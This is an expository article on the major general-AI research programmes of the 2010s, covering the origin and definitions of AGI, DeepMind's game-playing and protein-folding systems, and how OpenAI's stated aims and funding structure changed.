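# Major industrial general-AI research programmes of the 2010s and how their stated goals differed

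## What "general AI" meant in 2010 and why large organisations took it up

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can learn or perform a wide range of tasks, usually at human level or above. Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess, filtering spam or reading postcodes on envelopes. Every AI system in practical use in 2010 was narrow. Over the next ten years, several of the largest technology companies, two newcomers (DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco) and one very large European research project set out to build general intelligence, understand it or make some progress towards it. Their definitions of general intelligence varied, and they measured their progress with very different tests.

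How general a system is differs from how capable it is. A pocket calculator, George Musser's example in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, is superhuman but narrow. Definitions of AGI often combine the two. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), for example, requires a system to equal or exceed human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. A program that beats the world champion at one game meets the required level in that game but lacks the required breadth.

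### How the aim got its name

AI research began in the 1950s with the goal of building thinking machines, long before that goal was called general AI. According to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the mainstream moved away from it in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the problem had proved so hard, and turned to special-purpose solutions. By the 1990s the original goal had become slightly embarrassing. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who kept to it, told Musser that if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase".

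The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about war by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Hardly anyone noticed the phrase, which he used for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. He added that these systems need not be conscious.

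The term "artificial general intelligence" also came into use by a second route. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people working on narrow AI because it implied that their work was not real AI. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and would co-found DeepMind in 2010, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but the rival term "strong AI" implied that everyone else's AI was weak. "Strong AI" also already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote in *Artificial general intelligence* that this body of work had previously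 had no name, and that it was distinguished by an explicit focus on engineering general intelligence in the short term.

A small community formed around the label. About forty researchers came to a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006; annual conferences followed from 2008 and a journal from 2009. Goertzel told Luke Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the workshop showed him how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even projects, that they kept quiet to protect their reputations. He is not a neutral witness, since by his own account he wanted to attract money and collaborators to his projects. The subject may still have been less taboo by then than the label, since Goertzel (2007) also mentions several recent workshops on "human level intelligence" at mainstream AI conferences.

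AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises a questionnaire answered by 21 attendees of the 2009 AGI conference. Eleven were academics, six of them doctoral students, and only two were researchers at major corporations. Their median estimate of when a machine would have an even chance of passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) was 2040, though people who attend an AGI conference are probably more optimistic than their colleagues. A strong majority also expected human-level AI to come from designs that integrate several approaches, whereas the companies that took up the aim a few years later mostly bet on a single technique.

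### Legg and Hutter's definition

The field had a name but still needed a way to measure its progress. The best-known attempt to provide one was *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Legg had been Marcus Hutter's doctoral student. The two surveyed some seventy informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They then expressed this definition mathematically.

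Legg and Hutter borrowed the framework for this from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal. The agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward from the environment. Its only task is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed (0, 1 or 2) and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess 1, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%, so a learner that keeps track of its winnings will gradually shift to guessing 2 without being told about the bias. Chess also fits this framework, with a reward for winning, and with some imagination so does nearly any task.

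The definition adds up an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and E is the set of all environments. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so the agent's expected reward is multiplied by 1/1,024 for an environment with a 10-bit description and by about a millionth for one with a 20-bit description.

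Nobody can average evenly over infinitely many environments, so some must be given more weight than others. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

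The formula sensibly gives narrow AI a low score. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does very well in one environment, but chess is complex enough that the formula gives it little weight, and the machine is useless everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards.

Nobody can calculate the score, however. Finding K for an environment means making sure that no shorter program describes it, which requires checking what the shorter programs do. Some of them run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. Legg and Hutter accept this, writing that they offer a definition and that a practical test is a separate task. Legg took up that task at DeepMind. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011)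 describes a test that generates random programs in a tiny programming language with eight basic symbols, treats each program as an environment, discards those that run too long, and averages an agent's rewards over the rest.

That exercise also exposed a weakness. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the choice of language determines which environments count as simple. The difference is at most a constant in theory, but Legg and Veness concede that it can significantly change the results for agents of limited power, which include all real agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weighting. The informal definition has lasted better than the formal sum. Everitt and colleagues still used it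 in 2018, when they judged every existing AI less intelligent than a human because none could achieve goals outside a rather narrow domain.

### Deep learning and evaluation tasks

Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't specify how an agent should work internally. Most of the companies settled on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers to find useful patterns in raw data. For example, a network that recognises handwritten digits might receive the 784 brightness values of a 28-by-28-pixel image of a 7. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of these values, applies a simple function to it and passes the result to the next layer. This continues until the last layer produces ten scores, one per digit. If "1" scores higher than "7", the training procedure calculates how much each weight contributed to the mistake and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. After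 many thousands of labelled examples, the early layers usually respond to strokes and edges and the later ones to whole shapes, although no programmer described a stroke or an edge. Deep learning combines easily with reinforcement learning, with a deep network choosing the actions and the reward guiding the changes to its weights.

An evaluation task is a game, dataset or contest on which researchers score a system. It becomes a benchmark when many groups share it in a standard form. To evaluate a network that recognises digits, researchers would count its errors on images it never saw in training. Scores are often reported beside a human baseline, which depends heavily on who the humans were and the conditions they worked under. A raw game score means little by itself, so researchers compare it with both random play and a human tester's score. If random play earns 100 points, a human tester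 earns 1,100 and the program earns 600, the program's human-normalised score is 50%, halfway between random play and that tester. The same program would get a lower percentage against a more practised tester.

### One method or one system

Suppose a laboratory trains a learning program on one video game until it plays well, then wipes the weights and trains the same program on a second game with equal success. The laboratory has a general method, meaning one learning procedure that it retrains from scratch for each task. It does not have a general system, meaning one trained system that performs many tasks without retraining, because each trained version can play only its own game. "Our AI mastered both games" is a fair description of the method, but readers will almost certainly think it means that one trained system can play both.

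Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial general intelligence* (2020), reposted from MIT Technology Review, calls this the step from "one-algorithm" to "one-brain" and counts it among the biggest open challenges in AI. According to the article, even a one-brain AI would be a better general-purpose tool but not yet a true intelligence.

The definitions current around 2010 did little to distinguish a general learning method from a single system with many skills. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the agent enters every environment with an empty history, so a method that learns each task afresh can score very well if it learns fast. Wang quotes a 2007 formulation by himself and Goertzel that requires an AGI only to have the "potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". A good general method arguably has that potential. A company could therefore present a general method as progress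 towards AGI in good faith, while the public pictured something closer to a single mind with many skills.

### What changed around 2012

In 2012 deep learning won the annual ImageNet competition, which most of the field was watching. Programs had to sort pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network with eight layers of adjustable weights, trained on 1.2 million images. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a large gap for a contest in which progress normally came in small steps.

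Training the network took five to six days on two video-game graphics processors that cost about $500 each. These chips do thousands of simple calculations in parallel, which suits both game graphics and neural networks. The three researchers also found that removing any one of the middle layers made the results worse, and they expected faster chips and bigger datasets to bring further gains. Companies that already owned warehouses of computers and enormous stores of photographs, speech and text therefore had good reason to take up the method.

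The photograph classifier was relevant to general AI because of its method. Networks of the same broad family had recently improved speech recognition too, and it was at least reasonable to hope that one way of learning would work for vision, speech, language and control. The classifier itself performed a very narrow task, so its result was not evidence of general intelligence.

Few people knew how to make such networks work, and most of them were in a handful of university groups. Companies quickly began recruiting them. Google bought the Toronto researchers' start-up in March 2013. Facebook hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of image-recognising networks, that December, Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and Baidu hired Andrew Ng from Stanford a few months later. Besides money, a laboratory could offer such people things such as freedom to publish and a grand long-term problem to work on.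 Recruiting in this way probably helped make it respectable for a company to talk about general intelligence, though it is hard to say how much.

### The eight programmes

Surveys in 2017 and 2020 counted dozens of AGI projects, many of them little known outside the field. Six programmes stand out for their size and their stated interest in general intelligence: DeepMind, OpenAI, Facebook AI Research, Microsoft, the European Union's Human Brain Project, and the Chinese companies Baidu and Tencent, counted together. Their interest varied widely, from DeepMind, which existed to pursue general intelligence, to Baidu and Tencent, where it was a minor aim.

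Google Brain built some of the decade's most influential neural networks without declaring AGI as its goal, while IBM promoted its quiz-playing machine Watson as the start of an era of "cognitive computing". Both programmes were under way before the 2012 result. Google Brain began in 2011, and Watson won its televised match the same year. Which projects count as AGI is open to dispute. Wang leaves Watson and DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, off his list of representative AGI projects because neither was clearly aimed at AGI.

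## DeepMind: one learning method tested on games

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a video-game developer and a neuroscientist, and Legg brought the definition of intelligence that he and Hutter had published three years earlier. Hassabis recalled their business plan in a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) published: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." Solving intelligence meant building AGI and ideally also learning what intelligence is. Hassabis says that "everything else" meant the big questions in science and medicine. He remembers that investors were confused.

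Hassabis was already using almost the same words as the slogan at a Google event in 2015. IBTimes UK reported that he compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme and said that more than 100 research scientists were "working on solving AI". Google had bought DeepMind the year before for £300 million. Hassabis presented the two companies' missions as compatible, since Google wanted to organise the world's information and he described AGI as a process that automatically turns unstructured information into usable knowledge. DeepMind remained a separate laboratory within Google until it merged with Google Brain in 2023.

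### Why games

In 2010, almost nobody had used reinforcement learning on a large problem. Researchers mostly tried it on toy tasks, such as finding a way across a small grid. Games were harder but still manageable. People had designed them to be challenging, a program could play them millions of times without breaking anything, and the score could serve as the reward.

Atari 2600 games also suited Legg and Hutter's idea of intelligence as success in many environments. The Arcade Learning Environment, a research platform that predated DeepMind's Atari work, let one program play dozens of them, from table tennis to shooting and exploring. DeepMind did not design the games, so it could not have shaped them to suit its method. But the games all have fixed rules and exact scores, and failure has no serious consequences. Few tasks outside games are like that, so a high score does not show how well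 the same method would work when goals are vague or mistakes are serious.

### How the Atari system worked

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN. The program received the pixels on the screen, the changes in score, a signal when the game ended and a list of the available joystick moves. It had no access to the game's internal record of where the ball or the enemies were.

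DQN converts each Atari screen of 210 by 160 pixels to grey, reduces it to 84 by 84, and stacks the four latest images, because a single image does not show which way a ball is moving. In the 2013 version, two layers of the network apply small pattern detectors across the picture, a third combines their results, and the last produces one number for each available move. That number, the Q-value, estimates the total reward still to come if the program makes the move now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The program normally makes the move with the highest Q-value. During training it also moves at random, all the time at first and one time in ten after the first million frames, so that it can discover moves it has undervalued.

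The first Q-values are worthless, and nobody supplies correct ones. Q-learning, a method from the late 1980s, gets round this by using each estimate to correct the one before it. After each move the program knows the reward r and the new screen s′, from which it calculates a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and the last term is the highest Q-value on the new screen. Suppose that in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the network values a move at 5.5. The ball breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and the best Q-value on the next screen is 5. If γ is 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. The estimate was 0.45 too low, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the square of that error. Over many such corrections, the network learns to assign higher values first to moves that score and then to the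 moves that lead up to them.

Learning from screens in the order they appear works badly, because neighbouring screens are nearly identical and the program's current behaviour skews the data. If it mostly moves left, for example, most of its new experience comes from the left side. DQN therefore stores its recent experience, up to a million frames in the 2013 version, and trains on small random samples from it. This technique, called experience replay, was already about twenty years old. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, DQN's performance deteriorated severely without it.

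No one at DeepMind could be sure the combination would work. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that for what felt like six months the system could not win a point at Pong, a simple table-tennis game, while the company was spending its first couple of million dollars. Then it won a point, and soon it was winning whole games.

### What the Atari scores measured

The 2013 paper covered seven games, using the same network design and nearly the same settings for each. In Space Invaders, the program had to act on every third frame instead of every fourth, because otherwise the blinking lasers would never have appeared in its input. DQN beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three: Breakout, Enduro and Pong. On Seaquest, it averaged 1,705 points to the human's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues thought games like Seaquest were harder because they require a long-term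 strategy.

In February 2015 the team published results for 49 games in the journal Nature, under the title *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. The human baseline was now a professional games tester. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a follow-up from DeepMind, lists the raw scores. In Breakout, random play earned 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so the human-normalised score is

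$$100 \times \frac{401.2 - 1.7}{31.8 - 1.7} = 100 \times \frac{399.5}{30.1} \approx 1{,}327\%$$

In Montezuma's Revenge, the human tester scored 4,366.7 points, while random play and DQN both scored 0, so DQN's normalised score was 0%. The player has to get past several obstacles and fetch a key before scoring any points. Random moves almost never get that far, so Q-learning has no reward to work back from. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists four improved versions of DQN, all of which also scored 0.

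The average for these two games would be 664%, which is far from the result in either game. The Nature paper's main result was instead the number of games in which DQN reached at least 75% of the tester's score, which was 29 of 49. "Human-level" in the title therefore means at least three quarters of one professional's score in a majority of the games.

Even that count depended on how each test game began. Atari games have no randomness of their own, so the same moves always produce the same game, and a program can score well by memorising a routine. The Nature team guarded against this by starting each test with a random period of inaction. The 2015 follow-up also started games from 100 positions reached in a human professional's play and allowed up to 30 minutes instead of five. Under these conditions, DQN still scored 1,149% on Breakout, but the number of games in which it reached the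 75% mark fell from 29 to 19, and in seven games it did worse than random play.

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The design and learning procedure stayed the same, but the weights started afresh each time, and even the number of outputs varied with the available moves. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues had written that they wanted "a single neural network agent" able to learn as many games as possible, which a reader could easily take to mean one network that plays them all. DQN was a general and striking method, but the network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong. IBTimes UK also exaggerated when it called DQN the first AI system capable of learning tasks independently, since TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, had taught itself to play at a superhuman level some twenty years earlier.

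### What DQN had learned

In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Liang, Machado and colleagues tested how much DQN's success depended on its deep network's apparent ability to discover for itself what matters on a screen. They replaced the network with a fixed list of simple yes-or-no features, the same for every game, and their program learned only how much weight to give each one. A typical feature records whether a yellow patch lies a certain distance below a red one. Others capture movement by comparing the current screen with the one five frames earlier.

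They trained this system 24 times on each game. The best run passed the 75% mark in 34 of the 49 games and the median run in 20, compared with 29 for DQN's single run. Liang and colleagues judged their system competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall. It also needed much less computation. On the same ordinary processor, it made 56 to 300 decisions a second, depending on the game, while DQN made about five.

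Liang and colleagues also criticised DeepMind's testing. With one training run per game, nobody could tell a typical result from a lucky one. The Nature team had also scored the best version of each network from any point in training, which can hide a system that learns well and then collapses, and had given DQN game-specific help, such as ending a training round whenever it lost a life. Liang and colleagues did not retrain DQN themselves because that would have taken too much computation, so their comparison is rough. They had also modelled their features on the structure of DQN's network, and they wrote that they did not mean to diminish DQN's importance. Their result weakens the case that high Atari scores show insightful learning. Their features rely on the flat colours and blocky shapes of Atari graphics, so they are not a substitute for deep learning elsewhere.

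*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, raised a different objection, that DQN needed far more practice than people and could not switch goals as easily. DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, which is about 38 days of continuous play, while the human tester practised for about two hours. The paper's main example was Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo and DQN's normalised score was only 6%. A person who has learned the game can switch at once to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, but DQN would have to learn again because its Q-values all refer to one goal. Lake and his co-authors concluded that machines need something like the early understanding of objects and other agents that children bring to new tasks.

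Ken Kansky and colleagues at Vicarious, a Californian AI company, tested this kind of flexibility in *Schema Networks* (2017). They trained programs on Breakout and then altered the game, for example by moving the paddle slightly higher or putting a wall in the middle, without retraining the programs. A3C, a faster DeepMind successor to DQN, did much worse on the altered versions. Vicarious's program, which had learned rules about which objects affect which, did far better. But Vicarious had given it a list of the objects and their positions, whereas A3C had to work from pixels. The experiment is good evidence that A3C had not learned what a paddle is in any sense a person would recognise. It is weaker evidence for Vicarious's alternative, because finding the objects is a large part of the problem.

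DeepMind researchers, including Hassabis and Legg, replied to Lake and his co-authors in a commentary called *Building Machines That Learn and Think for Themselves*. They agreed that an intelligent agent needs a model of how the world works, but they wanted agents to learn such models themselves, with as little human engineering as possible. This was a disagreement about research strategy, which Atari scores could not have settled.

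### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's Go programs came closer to putting that strategy into practice, because each version used less human knowledge than the last. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. Every stone is worth the same, so a program cannot judge a position by counting pieces as a chess program can.

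AlphaGo used one deep network to suggest moves and another to estimate who would win. Before each move, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search used both networks to explore many possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the networks rated highly or that it had not yet examined much. The networks learned first from human experts' moves and then from self-play, as *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) recounts. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in Seoul.

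| System | Human input dropped | Human input kept |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | Hand-written rules for judging a position | Human games, some hand-made features, board symmetries, rules of Go, tree search |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, hand-made features | Board symmetries, rules of Go, tree search |
| AlphaZero (2017–18) | Board symmetries, most tuning for a particular game | Rules of each game, tree search |

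AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and had only itself to learn from. The search usually finds a better move than the network would suggest unaided, so the network can learn by imitating the search. That improves the next search, which gives the network something better to imitate. Training minimises the following quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

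The first term is the squared difference between the predicted result v and the actual result z. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, which counts as 1, this term is 0.64. The second term shrinks as the network's move probabilities p approach the probabilities π produced by the search, and the third penalises large weights. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of training the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

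AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, or Japanese chess. A Go position stays equivalent when the board is rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero had used this to get eight training examples from each position. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forwards, so AlphaZero did not use this method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none against Stockfish, a leading chess program. Chess programmers objected because Stockfish had a fixed minute for every move, which made its time management useless, and only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed.

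A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a longer match under tournament-style time limits in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6, and it also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a library of openings. The objection had been fair, but AlphaZero was still the stronger program. The 2017 abstract's claim that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours did need revising. In the 2018 experiments, which used fewer chips to train the networks, it needed 30 hours to overtake the Go program that had beaten Lee.

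*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with showing for the first time that a game program can be both general and strong. That is fair if "general" refers to the learning method. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, as it had with DQN, so the one that played chess could not play Go. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) describes AlphaZero as having mastered any two-player game in which both players can see the whole position, but DeepMind's papers tested it on three games.

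In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus questioned DeepMind's description of its programs as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. He argued that people had designed AlphaZero's tree search and that it was there from the start, so the program was evidence for building in some structure. In their 2018 AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues use *tabula rasa* more narrowly, to mean without human knowledge or data specific to the game, and the description is accurate in that sense. Marcus still has a point about what the result implies, because the search needs exact rules to simulate the future, and an agent seldom has them outside board games.

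### One agent for thirty tasks

DeepMind had meanwhile built a test bed for broader skills. *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) presented a three-dimensional world, based on the shooting game Quake III Arena, for research on general AI. The paper opens with Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. The agent sees the world in first person, and its tasks include collecting apples while avoiding lemons, finding its way through mazes, some of them new every time, and playing laser tag. Unlike an Atari screen, the view shows only a small part of the world, so the agent often has to remember what it saw earlier.

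Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, used an enlarged set of 30 tasks to train one agent with one set of weights. Nothing in its input told it which task it was doing. Many copies of the agent played at once and sent records of their play to a central learner. By the time a record arrived, the learner had usually changed, so the record showed the choices of a slightly outdated agent. IMPALA corrects for this by giving each recorded action a weight:

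$$\rho = \min\left(\bar{\rho},\ \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\right)$$

Here μ is the probability that the outdated agent would take action a in situation x, π is the learner's probability for the same action, and the cap ρ̄ was 1 in the main experiments. If the outdated agent would choose the action half the time and the learner a fifth of the time, the record has a weight of 0.4.

The best version reached an average human-normalised score of 49.4% on the 30 tasks, compared with 23.8% for A3C. Espeholt and colleagues capped the score for each task at 100%, so that a very high score on one could not hide failure on another. With such a cap, DQN's average for Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge would be 50%. They also trained 30 specialist agents, one per task, which averaged 44.5%. A single agent trained on all 30 tasks, with the same network and comparable tuning, averaged 46.5%. Training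 on some tasks apparently helped with others, especially laser tag and tasks with verbal instructions.

Results on Atari were less encouraging. One agent that learned all 57 games reached a median score of 59.7% of human performance. Its mean score was 176.9%, against 957.6% for separately trained IMPALA networks. Still, IMPALA was general in a way that DQN and AlphaZero were not, at least within its own collection of tasks, because one network could learn many of them. It drew far less public attention than AlphaGo, perhaps because its median Atari score was well below human level. DeepMind took the one-network approach much further with Gato in 2022.

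### AlphaStar and the question of fair conditions

In January 2019 DeepMind presented AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Players build bases and command armies in real time and cannot see what the opponent is doing in unexplored areas. AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, each by five games to none. Unlike AlphaZero, it began training by imitating human games.

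Many players doubted that the contest had been fair. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional. Critics answered that in battle it made short bursts of well over 1,000 precise actions a minute, whereas many of a professional's clicks are redundant. AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. DeepMind had trained a new version that used a camera, and Komincz beat it in a live game during the presentation. That version had trained for only a week, so its one loss is weak evidence of how much the camera mattered.

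DeepMind then tested AlphaStar under new conditions, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues described in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II*, published in Nature in October 2019. This version had a camera-like view and was limited to 22 actions in any five seconds. It played anonymously on the game's public server and ranked above 99.8% of active players there. This claim was better supported than January's, but also more modest, since the ranking didn't amount to beating the world's best players. AlphaStar also used a separate trained network for each of the game's three factions, so it was not a single general player even within StarCraft II.

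### AlphaFold and the second half of the aim

Hassabis now describes games as a route to science. In his 2026 essay he writes that the victory in Seoul convinced him the technology was ready for "our real goal of accelerating scientific breakthroughs". At Stanford he said that DeepMind started AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as soon as the team got home.

Statements from the 2010s partly support his account. In 2017, Silver and Hassabis said that techniques like AlphaGo Zero's might help with protein folding, energy use and new materials. But the near-term uses that IBTimes UK reported in 2015 were closer to Google's business, and included better YouTube recommendations as well as healthcare. Science was part of the plan throughout the decade, but the 2026 account makes the move from games to proteins look more direct than it did at the time.

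A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding one shape by experiment could take years, and after decades of work a public database held about 150,000 of them. AlphaFold 2 learned from these known shapes and in 2020 predicted new ones, in many cases almost as accurately as experiments. DeepMind later published free predictions for some 200 million proteins, with an estimate of how reliable each part of a prediction is. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

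DeepMind's plan in 2010 was to solve intelligence first and then use it on everything else. With AlphaFold, it achieved a large scientific success without first solving intelligence. Hassabis himself calls AlphaFold a specialised system, and it can only predict biological structures. It also has less in common with the game programs than he suggests. He compares narrowing down a protein's possible folds to narrowing down the moves in Go, but AlphaFold 2 used neither self-play nor tree search. From its work on games, DeepMind mainly carried over its skill with deep networks and its habit of picking problems with a clear measure of success.

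Hassabis writes that DeepMind's scientific models, including AlphaFold, are "highly specialized" and that fundamental breakthroughs, such as limitless clean energy, will need general systems that can connect different subjects. In June 2026, he expected AGI around 2030, give or take a year.

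## OpenAI: general AI for public benefit, and how the plan changed

OpenAI opened in San Francisco in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers behind the 2012 ImageNet network, left Google to direct the research, and Greg Brockman came from the payments company Stripe as chief technology officer. OpenAI's founders wanted to build general AI, as DeepMind's did, but they said more about who should control it and who should benefit. Their plan on those points changed a good deal in under four years.

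### Three statements of the aim

*Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015) states the organisation's goal as advancing "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make money. Brockman and Sutskever, who signed the announcement, wrote of human-level AI, which would match people on virtually every intellectual task, and did not use the term AGI. They thought nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and wanted there to be a leading laboratory by then that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

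By the time OpenAI had a staff of 60, its website described its mission as building safe AGI and spreading the benefits widely. OpenAI then published its Charter in April 2018. In March 2019, *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) announced a new company that could take investors' money.

| | Announcement, 2015 | Charter, 2018 | Capped-profit notice, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | The same, mainly by trying to build safe AGI |
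| Money | Non-profit; $1 billion committed | Will need "substantial resources" | Will need billions; investors and staff may earn capped returns |
| Publishing | Researchers strongly encouraged to publish; any patents shared | Most research published now, less expected later | No commitment |
| Rivals | Free collaboration | Stop competing and help, in certain conditions | Willing to merge, even if investors get nothing |

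In the Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Legg and Hutter had measured intelligence by success across all computable environments, most of which have no economic value. OpenAI's definition is easier to picture because it refers to the labour market, but OpenAI did not explain how to count "most". A system that could do the majority of the world's occupations might still cover less than half of all working hours or wages. The plural "systems" would also allow a large collection of specialised programs to meet the definition without any one of them being general.

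Under the Charter's most unusual clause, OpenAI would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and did not name anyone else to judge whether a rival qualified, so the promise would be hard to enforce. In private, OpenAI's founders doubted DeepMind, the most likely candidate. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk in September 2017 that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under its leader, Demis Hassabis.

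The change on publishing was less abrupt than it appears from the table. Limits on openness were part of the plan from the start, though few readers of the 2015 announcement would have guessed it. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) contains a copy of the announcement posted the day it came out, in which AI is to be spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that three weeks before the launch, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

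### The profit cap and Microsoft's billion

OpenAI explained the 2019 change by saying that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would need billions of dollars for computers and staff. Because a charity cannot sell shares, it created a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, which could pay investors and employees up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in. Anything above that belonged to the original non-profit.

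For investors in the first round, the multiple was 100. If an investor put in an amount I and the stake eventually earned R, the split was

$$\text{investor} = \min(R,\ 100I), \qquad \text{non-profit} = \max(0,\ R - 100I)$$

An investor who put in $10 million could keep up to $1 billion. If the stake earned $300 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it earned $1.5 billion, the non-profit would receive $500 million. Some people worried that the cap would rarely make a difference, because very few investments return a hundredfold, and TechCrunch used the same $10 million figure to explain their concern. OpenAI answered that AGI would create orders of magnitude more value than the company owed its investors. The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on an almost unprecedented scale, which it said was its aim.

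Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in "single digits". With a cap of nine times, the same $10 million could return at most $90 million.

The non-profit's board also kept control of the partnership. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors agreed in writing that the Charter came first, even if they lost their money.

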